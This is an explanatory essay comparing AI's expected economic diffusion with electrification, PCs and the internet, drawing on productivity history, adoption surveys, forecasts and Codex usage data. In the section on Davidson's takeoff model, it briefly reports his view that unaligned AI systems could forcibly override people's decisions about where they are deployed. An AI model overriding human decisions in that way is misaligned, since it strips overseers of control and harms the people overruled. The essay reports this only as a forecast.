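# Arguments that AI will diffuse faster than past general-purpose technologies

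## Why earlier technologies took decades, and what is disputed about AI

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. All three worked decades before they raised national output much. Many economists expect a similar delay with artificial intelligence (AI). Others argue that the delay will be much shorter, because people can use AI through devices and networks they already have, and because AI systems may do part of the slow work of integrating AI into businesses.

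Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy, from first use to routine use in production that has been reorganized around it. The diffusion lag is the time between when a technology becomes usable and when its effect appears in output or productivity. Complementary investment is spending on the new processes, skills, software, buildings and organization that a technology needs before it can raise output or productivity.

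### How American factories took up electricity

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made factory electrification the standard example of slow diffusion. David was trying to explain why productivity growth stayed low in the 1980s even though firms were spending heavily on computers. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have asked the same question about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Edison's lamp dates from 1879 and the first central power stations from 1881. Yet in 1899 electric lighting had reached only about 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to pass 50%. The gain in manufacturing productivity came in the early 1920s, some forty years after the first central station.

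What happened inside the factories explains much of that delay. Devine (1983) reconstructed this history in *From Shafts to Wires* from the writings of engineers of the time. A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to rows of machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

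Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Owners knew how to run shafts, and the motor required changes only where power entered the system, so they did not see this arrangement as incomplete. Factories next adopted "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, and finally "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor and there were no shafts.

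The large savings came with unit drive and went well beyond fuel. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how factories without overhead shafts could be single-story and lightly built. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved faster, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and scrapping a steam plant that still worked was unprofitable. The new design therefore appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and fabricated metals, and elsewhere only as old plants wore out. David adds that there was a shortage of architects and electrical engineers who understood the new kind of factory, because they had to learn it site by site, at the pace of new construction.

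Electricity also had to become cheap, and utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, by David and Wright's figures. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labor and capital combined) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

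David could statistically tie only about half of that jump to the growth in electric motor capacity. He and Wright also point to the end of mass European immigration, after which hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms responded to the higher wages by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic challenge to the story by asking whether factories were slow to reorganize or whether electricity was not yet worth buying for most of them. The study uses manufacturing records from large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Early power was cheap only near hydroelectric plants, because long-distance transmission was costly or impossible. The study therefore compares industries within each county that needed a lot of power with those that needed little,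 and tests whether the gap between them widened more where hydropower was near.

By 1900, productivity was growing faster in power-intensive industries near hydropower. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, those industries had also become more capital-intensive, changed the mix of skills they employed and widened their range of occupations. When the same researchers compared industries nationwide without accounting for location, they found the familiar long lag. This evidence suggests that much of the national delay came from waiting for cheap power.

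If access was the main obstacle to electrification, AI starts in the position of a county next to a dam, because most offices can already reach it. But Fiszbein and colleagues allow that the gains may have come largely from cheaper energy itself, and a shift in skills and capital within ten years is a much smaller change than the rebuilding of factories in the 1920s. Ristuccia and Solomou also use electricity to question whether a general-purpose technology must produce lasting productivity gains at all. Electrification is more useful for identifying which changes can be slow than for predicting how long AI will take.

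### The productivity J-curve

Part of any lag comes from how productivity is measured. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) builds on the fact that national accounts record complementary investment badly. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them onto rewriting its procedures and cleaning up its data. It pays the same wages and sells less, so its measured productivity falls. The ten are producing something valuable, but the accounts do not count it as output. Once the new procedures work, the firm sells more with the same recorded inputs, and its measured productivity grows faster than its true productivity. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

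Correcting productivity statistics for unmeasured assets can make a large difference. After adjusting American data for such assets related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure.

The J-curve explains why productivity might look flat while firms prepare for AI, but flat productivity is hard to interpret because a technology that does nothing would produce it too. Jobs data pose the same problem. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and its job creation or losses in American data through early 2026. Their model predicts this result at the pace firms have adopted AI, but they acknowledge that it is also what we would expect if AI had no effect on payrolls.

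### The case that AI will be slow

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the fullest version of the lag-based case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which each proceed at their own pace. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrated the three with an example from law. Creating the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in work where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind technical ability because institutions, organizations and regulators limit its speed.

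They returned to the argument in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, partly because readers had taken "normal" to mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects to be profound but gradual, even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, because most of the obstacles lie outside the technology. They now divide diffusion into two parts, individuals learning to use a tool and the structural, organizational or legal changes that often require many parties to act together. Changes of the second kind can stall almost indefinitely, as in air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

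Medicine is their example of high-stakes work. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision.

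Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them may use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, under 1% of users used one on any given day. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Low use was therefore at least partly due to users having to pick the model from a menu, which a product update fixed. They concede that instant deployment "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but they think diffusion feels much faster than it is because people hear about each new use and must decide at once whether to adopt it, whereas internet users in the 1990s had years to learn while prices fell.

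Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a new technical breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. This is consistent with their theory, but it means that news about what AI can do hardly tests it. Evidence that organizations were rebuilding themselves quickly would count against it. They accept that the whole thesis may be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems come to improve their own design.

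The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar forecast in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology). He recalls that in the late 1990s, enthusiasts said the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete. He thinks the economists who disagreed were basically right, because the internet's big effects came much later than promised. Steam, electricity and personal computers had all required firms to reorganize processes and build complementary capital, and he expects AI to need decades for the same reason. He wants to see AI's effects in the statistics on economic growth or the share of people in work, and does not consider millions of people paying about $10 a month for chatbots to be enough.

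Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee's counterargument that generative AI will take effect faster because it spreads over the internet and people can instruct it in ordinary language. He replies that adding economic value takes far more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. This is a fair reply to McAfee. But Hanson also says that he is not following the technical details and does not need to. He can ignore them only if the technology doesn't affect how fast firms reorganize, and people who expect AI to help with its own integration think it does.

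### Three speeds and five causes

People on opposite sides of this argument are often measuring different things: how fast people start using AI, how fast organizations rebuild their work around it, or how fast output rises. A survey showing that half of all workers have tried a chatbot is evidence of first use, but provides very little evidence about the other two. Hanson's forecast is about output, so very rapid first use would not contradict it.

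Comparisons between AI and electrification easily go wrong when they confuse how much a technology is used with how many people have used it. The well-known 50% mark, reached in about 1919, was electricity's share of factory horsepower. It measured intensity of use, or how much work is done with a technology. A count of factories with at least one electric motor would have given a different curve. The equivalent measure for AI is the share of work that people and firms do with it, which is much harder to determine than the number of users.

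Reorganization can also happen when new firms grow up around a technology and old ones shrink. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms founded in 1978 or later held 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998, a big change that took twenty years. Output can lag even longer because the gains have to spread beyond the sector where they start. David and Wright report that total factor productivity rose 76% in manufacturing over the 1920s but only about 22% across the private domestic economy.

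The causes of past lags fall under five heads, and the two main arguments for fast diffusion deal with different ones.

| Cause of lag | In factory electrification | What advocates of fast diffusion claim for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing infrastructure | Cheap power reached only some places before about 1917 | Networks already exist |
| Costly equipment | Owners had working steam plants and would not scrap them | Users already own phones and computers |
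| Scarce skills | Few architects and engineers knew how to design an electric factory | Plain language makes AI easy to use; AI may supply the technical expertise |
| Reorganization | The large gains needed new layouts and buildings | AI may do some of the redesign |
| Regulation | Utilities had to escape town-by-town control to build regional networks | Neither argument removes it |

The argument from existing devices and networks covers the first two rows and half of the third. Being able to type a question doesn't give someone the skill to rebuild an insurance company's claims department. The argument that AI can do its own integration addresses that gap and the fourth row, so any claim about the second speed depends mostly on it. Growth models, such as those of Erdil and Besiroglu and of Davidson, mainly concern the third.

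David saw a reason to expect that reorganizing around information technology would be harder than reorganizing around electricity. A steam plant eventually wears out, which forces its owner to decide what to build next. Firms have no such prompt to redesign their records and procedures, because these do not wear out in the same way.

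## The argument from existing devices, networks and ease of use

The simplest argument that AI will spread quickly is that people need to install almost nothing to use it. Most workers in rich countries already own a phone or computer with an internet connection. Basic access is free, and better access costs a modest subscription. People type or speak their requests in ordinary language, so they can start without learning a programming language or a new set of menus. And because the model runs in its maker's data centers, an improvement can reach every user on the day of its release, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install one. If earlier technologies spread slowly mainly because people had to wait for wiring, save up for machines and learn to operate them, AI should spread faster.

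### McAfee's case and Hanson's reply

In *Generally Faster* (2024), Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who wrote the report during a fellowship at Google, makes this argument at length. He expected generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) to start transforming the economy this decade. He also gives a reason that concerns firms more than individual users. Connecting a company's computer systems used to be slow and expensive, but modern software comes in modules with standard interfaces, so developers can join an AI model to other programs fairly quickly. He also cites a study in which call-center workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, and the benefits began to appear within a month.

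Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that creating value takes far more than language and an internet connection. He is responding to a shortened version of McAfee's argument, quoted from *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI* (2024), a summary on Google's blog that leaves out modular software. In the full report, McAfee comes closer to Hanson's view by conceding that the greatest benefits will come when people rethink processes and whole organizations, and that this has barely begun. McAfee expects this to happen quickly by historical standards, while Hanson expects it to take decades.

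McAfee has little support for his side of that disagreement. Standard interfaces help a programmer connect two systems, but a claims department still has to decide who approves a payment. He acknowledges that the studies he cites measured individual tasks.

### Workers who do not wait for their employers

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had used hospital software for predicting sepsis as an example of slow diffusion. The group argues that such software spread slowly because an institution had to adopt it. A medical director held meetings, paid the vendor millions of dollars, hired specialists to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and sent doctors to training. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan can type the plan into the chatbot without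 any of these steps.

As evidence, the group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The figure for doctors is somewhat suspect, because it is far above the roughly 12% in the American Medical Association survey who used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The gap probably reflects different questions or very different groups of doctors.

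The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that people adopt AI without permission. McAfee cites a 2023 survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries that found 28% already used generative AI at work. Of those users, 55% had used tools their employer had not approved, and 40% had used tools their employer had banned.

But an employer can't reorganize work around a tool it doesn't know its employees are using. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to draft letters in half the time has good reason to keep quiet, so the employer leaves the procedures for handling those letters unchanged, just as the Taftville mill kept its shafts and belts.

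The AI Futures Project also argues that the average adopter matters less than the boldest ones, and it names AI labs, governments and militaries. Labs are the best example because they are lightly regulated, know how to use their own models and already do so. For government, the group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, it cites $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies, although contracts are better evidence of planned use than of actual use.

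The argument that three small groups could set the pace of AI adoption for everyone else depends on a forecast about capabilities. Its proponents expect AI to begin improving itself inside the labs within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to help clear obstacles elsewhere, including bureaucratic ones. Anyone who rejects that forecast has much less reason to accept the argument, because bold adopters alone were not enough to speed up electrification. The tobacco industry electrified early, but most other industries waited until their old plants wore out.

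### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of AI use give very different numbers, mostly because they count different things. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) describe the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI, which they began in August 2024 and have repeated every quarter. In each round, about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 from a commercial panel answer online. The panel is not a random sample, so the economists recruit people to match the population on traits such as age, education and income, and then weight the answers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note that the results closely match government surveys on hours and earnings, two measures they did not use in recruiting. The newest results are in Nordqvist's news report *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative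 AI* (2026) and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role, so someone who opens a chatbot three times a year counts as a user. Its August 2025 round surveyed 23,068 employed adults (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and counted workers who use AI for their job at least once a month.

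Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10%. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, and 17% said yes in the first results. The sudden jump between the two series came largely from the change in wording.

| Population | What counts as use | Share | Source |
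|---|---|---|---|
| Employed adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job at all | 45%, May 2026 | Nordqvist |
| Employed adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for work in the past week | 39%, spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Employees | AI at least a few times a year | 53%, August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees | AI at least a few times a week | 32%, August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees | AI daily | 16%, August 2026 | Gallup |
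| Workers, including self-employed and gig workers | AI at least monthly | 45%, summer 2026 | Lazer and colleagues |
| Businesses with employees | AI in any business function | 24%, October 2026 | Esposito and Zhang |

Gallup's own figures range from 16% to 53%, depending on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Daily use has grown fastest, doubling from 8% in the second quarter of 2025. But use at work fell in a survey by Hartley and colleagues, one of several tracked in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

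*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of firms and 41% of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. Part of this gap arises because the Census figure for firms counts each one equally, regardless of size. Unofficial use by employees probably explains some of the rest. Adoption is far above average in some industries. In April, Fortune (2026) put it at 60% among computing and web hosting firms, citing a Goldman Sachs analysis of the Census data.

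### Where the clock starts

People who claim that AI is the fastest-spreading technology usually count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) say in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two. Esposito and Zhang instead count from what they consider each technology's first usable product, which for AI is GPT-2, a language model from February 2019. The table uses their figures for use at work and adds counts from ChatGPT and from the IBM PC, the first computer to become a mass standard.

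| Technology | Starting point | Share of workers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | First mass-market models, 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 25% after 3 years, 46% after 12 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 33% after less than 2 years, 45% after 3.5 |

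AI adoption is ahead of PC adoption whether the count starts with GPT-2 or ChatGPT, but it is ahead of internet adoption only if the count starts with ChatGPT. Figures for use at home show the same pattern. Between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Internet access reached that share of households in year five, while PC ownership took 22 years and electric service took 26. These comparisons are rough because the AI figures count adults who use the technology, while the others count households that have it.

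GPT-2 is a harsh starting point for measuring AI adoption. McAfee's report quotes a leading 2019 system's attempt to finish a sentence about the best thing AI can do, which was grammatical nonsense, and few people could have done useful work with such a system. Starting with ChatGPT is too generous, because it leaves out AI's early years, while the PC count starts in 1977 and includes the PC's early years. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a PC was a major purchase, so buying one showed more commitment than trying a free chatbot.

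Even if AI spreads only as fast as the internet did, that would still fit the argument from existing infrastructure, because the internet also spread largely over telephone lines and computers that people already had. But the internet is a poor precedent for expecting output to follow quickly, since Hanson himself uses it as an example of a slow payoff.

### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the adoption figures mainly because the figures don't show how little people use AI. They point out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to a finding from August 2024, this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding gain in labor productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%.

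The calculation multiplies the share of work hours in which people use AI by the productivity gain in each of those hours. The implied gain is 25% over an hour without AI, because 0.125 divided by 0.5 and 0.875 divided by 3.5 both equal 0.25.

By the second quarter of 2026, people were using generative AI in 6.3% of work hours, according to the FRED Blog. If AI made each of those hours 25% more productive, overall productivity would rise by about 1.6%. Workers' own estimates imply a slightly larger gain. The survey asks users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the past week's work without AI, and their answers add up to 2.2% of all hours worked, or a gain of about a third for each hour in which they used AI.

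Some of the apparent growth since 2024 comes from a change in the estimates. In the current series, assisted hours were already at 4.1% in the second half of 2024, above the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor used. Within that series, assisted hours have grown by about half in under two years.

A 2.2% gain raises the level of output once, so its effect on yearly growth depends on how quickly the gain increases. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of hours saved rises from 1.41% in late 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. If workers turned all of the saved time into extra output, this would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That would matter to an economy, but it is much smaller than the increase of more than four points in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

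These estimates could be off in either direction. People are guessing how long their work would have taken, and some may use the time they save to stop work earlier. On the other hand, the top answer in the survey is "more than 4 additional hours", which groups someone who saves five hours with someone who saves twenty. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24% save between one and eight hours. Even if everyone in both groups saved only the minimum, the average across all workers would be nearly an hour a week, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. That is close to the other survey's result, though both rely on self-reports.

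Use is also shallow within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used generative AI for. In most occupations and tasks where people use it, fewer than half of the workers do. Adoption is above 20% in four in five occupations but above 70% in only one in six, and no task has adoption above 70%.

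Bick and colleagues find signs that AI use will grow within occupations where it is still low. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and people whose work includes a task that suits AI well are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. People seem to make the effort to learn AI once, for an obvious use, and then find others. If so, use will grow even without new inventions.

The AI Futures Project objects to measuring adoption by hours of use. It points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. These examples are reasonable evidence that brief use can have a large influence, but they don't show much about economic output, because most of what an economy produces still takes many hours of work.

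If people used AI in half of all work hours, about eight times the current share, and it still made those hours 25% more productive, output per hour would rise by 12.5%. Over ten years, that is a little over one percentage point a year. A much larger effect would require a bigger gain in each assisted hour, which easy access alone does not provide.

### Which delays remain

For people with a good internet connection, cheap access to AI removes two things that slowed the spread of earlier technologies, missing infrastructure and expensive equipment. It helps people without a good connection less. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, but estimates that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

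Being able to use AI in plain language solves only part of the skills problem. Clerical and administrative workers do much of the work that researchers expected AI to affect most, yet they use it less than those predictions implied. Bick and colleagues suggest this may be because these workers have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy. A clerk who finds a chatbot easy to use may still not be allowed to put a customer's file into it. Use is often higher than predicted in jobs where people have a lot of autonomy.

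Firms also have to give models the right background information for complex work, according to Appel and colleagues' study of how businesses use Anthropic's models. Some companies must first do expensive work on their data and organization, and the need for this kind of complementary investment slowed electrification.

So far, AI has changed individual tasks more than how people work together. Gallup reports in *AI and Workplace Productivity* that the benefits are mainly in individual tasks. In Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate.

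## The argument that AI can do the work of reorganization

Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because few people knew how to redesign processes, write software and train staff around them. Some advocates of fast diffusion expect AI to do much of this complementary work itself, which steam engines and electric motors could not do.

In *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* (2024), Jason Crawford guesses that the AI transition will take decades. A reader wrote in a comment that fitting a new technology into existing processes takes a certain number of engineer-hours, adjusted for the engineers' competence. If AI can supply those hours, the work takes less calendar time. If AI also speeds up AI research, its competence rises and the remaining work goes faster still.

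The time this saves depends on how much of the delay is work that AI can do. Suppose an insurer needs 24 months to rebuild its claims department. Programming, documentation and training take 18 of them, and the other six are spent waiting for decisions from managers, lawyers and regulators. If AI made the programming, documentation and training ten times faster, the project would take just under eight months. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below six months unless the decisions also sped up.

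### The comparison with skilled immigrants

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that sufficiently capable AI would not need the economy to be rebuilt around it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes him comparing such AI to highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who join an economy almost immediately without anyone redesigning it for them. They find out where their skills are useful and learn an employer's systems on the job.

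Byrnes's comparison is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms and robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. Byrnes wrote in August 2025 that no such system existed, so the slow uptake of weaker systems is poor evidence against his argument.

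When a commenter on Crawford's essay made the same comparison, one reader objected that the median immigrant does not integrate within weeks, and that someone who quickly gets a job running an important desk at a bank is very unusual. Another reader replied that most immigrants have to work to eat. The two were using different standards, since odd jobs are much easier to find than positions of trust.

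Unlike AI, immigrants can also sign contracts, hold professional licenses and answer for mistakes in court. Employers have long experience of deciding how much to trust a new person, but they would have to work out much of this afresh for AI.

An AI worker that only takes over a human's role might also bring limited gains, as the motor in the basement at Taftville did. But labor receives about half of world output, far more than factories ever spent on steam power, so cheap and plentiful AI workers could raise output a lot even if organizations didn't change.

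Replacement can be very quick when one person controls the whole decision. In another comment on Crawford's essay, the owner of the website Gwern.net described looking for artists to draw decorative capital letters, which might have taken months of back-and-forth and cost thousands of dollars. He gave up on hiring artists the same night that image generators became good enough.

### Patel's claim that slow diffusion is an excuse

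People often explain AI's modest economic effect outside coding by saying that technologies diffuse slowly. Patel calls this "cope", an excuse that hides the fact that models lack abilities most jobs require. If models were really like human workers, he argues, companies would take them on faster than they hire people. A model could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. It would also be less risky than hiring a person, because the company could run another copy of a model that had already done the job well.

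Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But every lab prepares its slides differently, and building a separate training program for each lab's small tasks would cost more than it saved. A human assistant would learn from a few corrections.

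On this view, AI has little economic value until it can learn like that, and then companies adopt it very quickly. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and AGI to arrive within a decade or two. He thought AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He is therefore fairly cautious about how fast AI's abilities will grow, but he expects a very short diffusion lag.

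Patel's main evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI labs' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. But revenue also depends on price, and Patel expects fierce competition between labs, which would push the price of AI work well below the wages it replaced. Low revenue could therefore result from weak models, slow adoption or low prices.

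Crawford's history of steam supports Patel more than Crawford's conclusion suggests. The first practical steam engine, built by Thomas Newcomen in 1712, produced a back-and-forth motion that suited pumping but could not turn a mill. Some early factories used engines to pump water upstream so that it could run a water wheel. Engines also had to become much lighter and more efficient before they could drive a locomotive. Much of the century between Newcomen's engine and the railways was spent waiting for better engines, so the slow transition does not by itself show that users were slow to reorganize.

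### Davidson's capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

In work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Tom Davidson distinguished between two kinds of AI takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities rise as they approach and pass human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's actual effect on the world rises over the same period. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson 2023) measures capabilities takeoff as the number of years between when AI could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by how much people earn doing it.

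Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* counts AI as "readily" able to perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organizations could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. A model that could handle insurance claims only after three years of restructuring would not meet this standard, however well it reasoned, but one that learned the insurer's procedures by itself might. Davidson's measure of ability therefore already includes some reorganization, and AI can improve on this measure by needing less reorganization.

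Automating part of a job is hard because the tasks depend on each other, and companies have usually arranged them for one person who knows the whole context. Companies normally restructure the work so that a machine can take over some of it, but this typically takes decades. Davidson argues that if AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in a few years, companies won't have time to restructure. Systems that fit into existing work with few changes would then matter most, and AI that can do part of a job may arrive only slightly before AI that can do all of it.

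The argument depends on AI improving that fast for other reasons. Davidson gives several, including rising investment and AI's contribution to AI research. If progress takes twenty years instead, companies will have time to restructure around partial automation, and the history of earlier technologies becomes a better guide to how AI will spread.

Davidson's median estimate for the length of capabilities takeoff was about three years. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and an 80% chance that it would last less than ten. He warned that these probabilities were not robust.

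He expected impact takeoff to be slower if developers manage to align AI, meaning that it does what they intend. Actual deployment would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Since AI can hardly be deployed in 20% of tasks before it is able to do them, these estimates put near-complete deployment at least seven years after AI could do every cognitive task. That is much longer than three years, but still short compared with the forty years electricity took to raise manufacturing productivity.

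Davidson gives three reasons for the gap. New technologies normally take decades to have a noticeable effect on growth. Workers and organizations that AI is about to replace will try to block it. And people will be cautious about letting AI make nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe, so the need for human approval will limit its effect for some time.

The gap between AI's capabilities and its impact might also close. A lab might at first keep its best AI in-house to speed up its own research, then release superhuman systems all at once. Those systems might quickly overcome the barriers that had stopped weaker ones, for example by honestly persuading regulators to allow wider use. Davidson expects a much smaller gap in AI research, where regulation is lighter and labs have strong reasons to use what they build. If AI is not aligned, he expects impact to rise faster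 than capabilities, because AI systems could forcibly override people's decisions about where to use them.

The ten-year figure is Davidson's judgment, and his model does not include these deployment delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey implied a far longer wait. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires deployment. These estimates are unstable, since the date for full automation had been 2164 in the survey a year earlier, and rewording a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

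### How people have reorganized work around Codex

Codex is OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by reading files, running programs and changing documents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people used Codex up to June 2026. OpenAI paid all of the researchers, two of them business-school academics working as contractors and the rest employees. They sorted requests with automated classifiers, without reading the messages themselves, and compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own workers.

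| Measure, June 2026 | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text that the two products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during a week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" during a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

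Running several agents at once changes a person's job, because the person now assigns and reviews the agents' work. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more at some point during the week. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, such as a team's writing standards or the steps for a recurring report. Writing one is a small complementary investment that colleagues can use immediately. The share of all Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June.

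People also gave Codex longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of users on personal plans made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI classifier estimated these times from a 0.1% sample of accounts that had agreed to share data for training. The figures are based on what people requested, and some of the requests may have failed.

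Johnston and colleagues suggest that new ways of working may spread faster than electrification did because they are cheap to try. A factory owner had to rebuild a plant to test a new layout, while a team can try a new division of work with agents and drop it if it fails. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure what such experiments cost, and they say their data do not fully capture organizational redesign.

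The evidence that AI did the reorganizing is much weaker. Codex does some of the technical work of integration, since configuring applications and maintaining engineering systems are among its most common uses. But people decided how to divide the work, and OpenAI ran training sessions to get its departments to adopt the tool.

### Authority, tacit knowledge and sign-off

A simple task can be hard to do inside a company. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who has to determine a group of workers' official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential. The paper calls this organizational difficulty,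 as distinct from the technical difficulty of the task itself.

They used an AI model to check how many of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, included any of six kinds of organizational difficulty. Only 23% were described as including any, although the share was 33% among those published in 2026. When benchmarks covered authority, it was usually as a written policy, and they almost never covered working with colleagues. Since so few benchmarks test for organizational difficulty, high scores do not show whether a model can join a company as easily as Byrnes's immigrant.

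Better AI would remove some organizational difficulties. Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice and cannot easily put into words, such as a biologist's sense of how her lab's slides look. An AI agent would pick it up if it could learn on the job as well as a person does. But a company or the law would still have to grant even a smarter model the authority to approve a payment or sign off on a drug trial.

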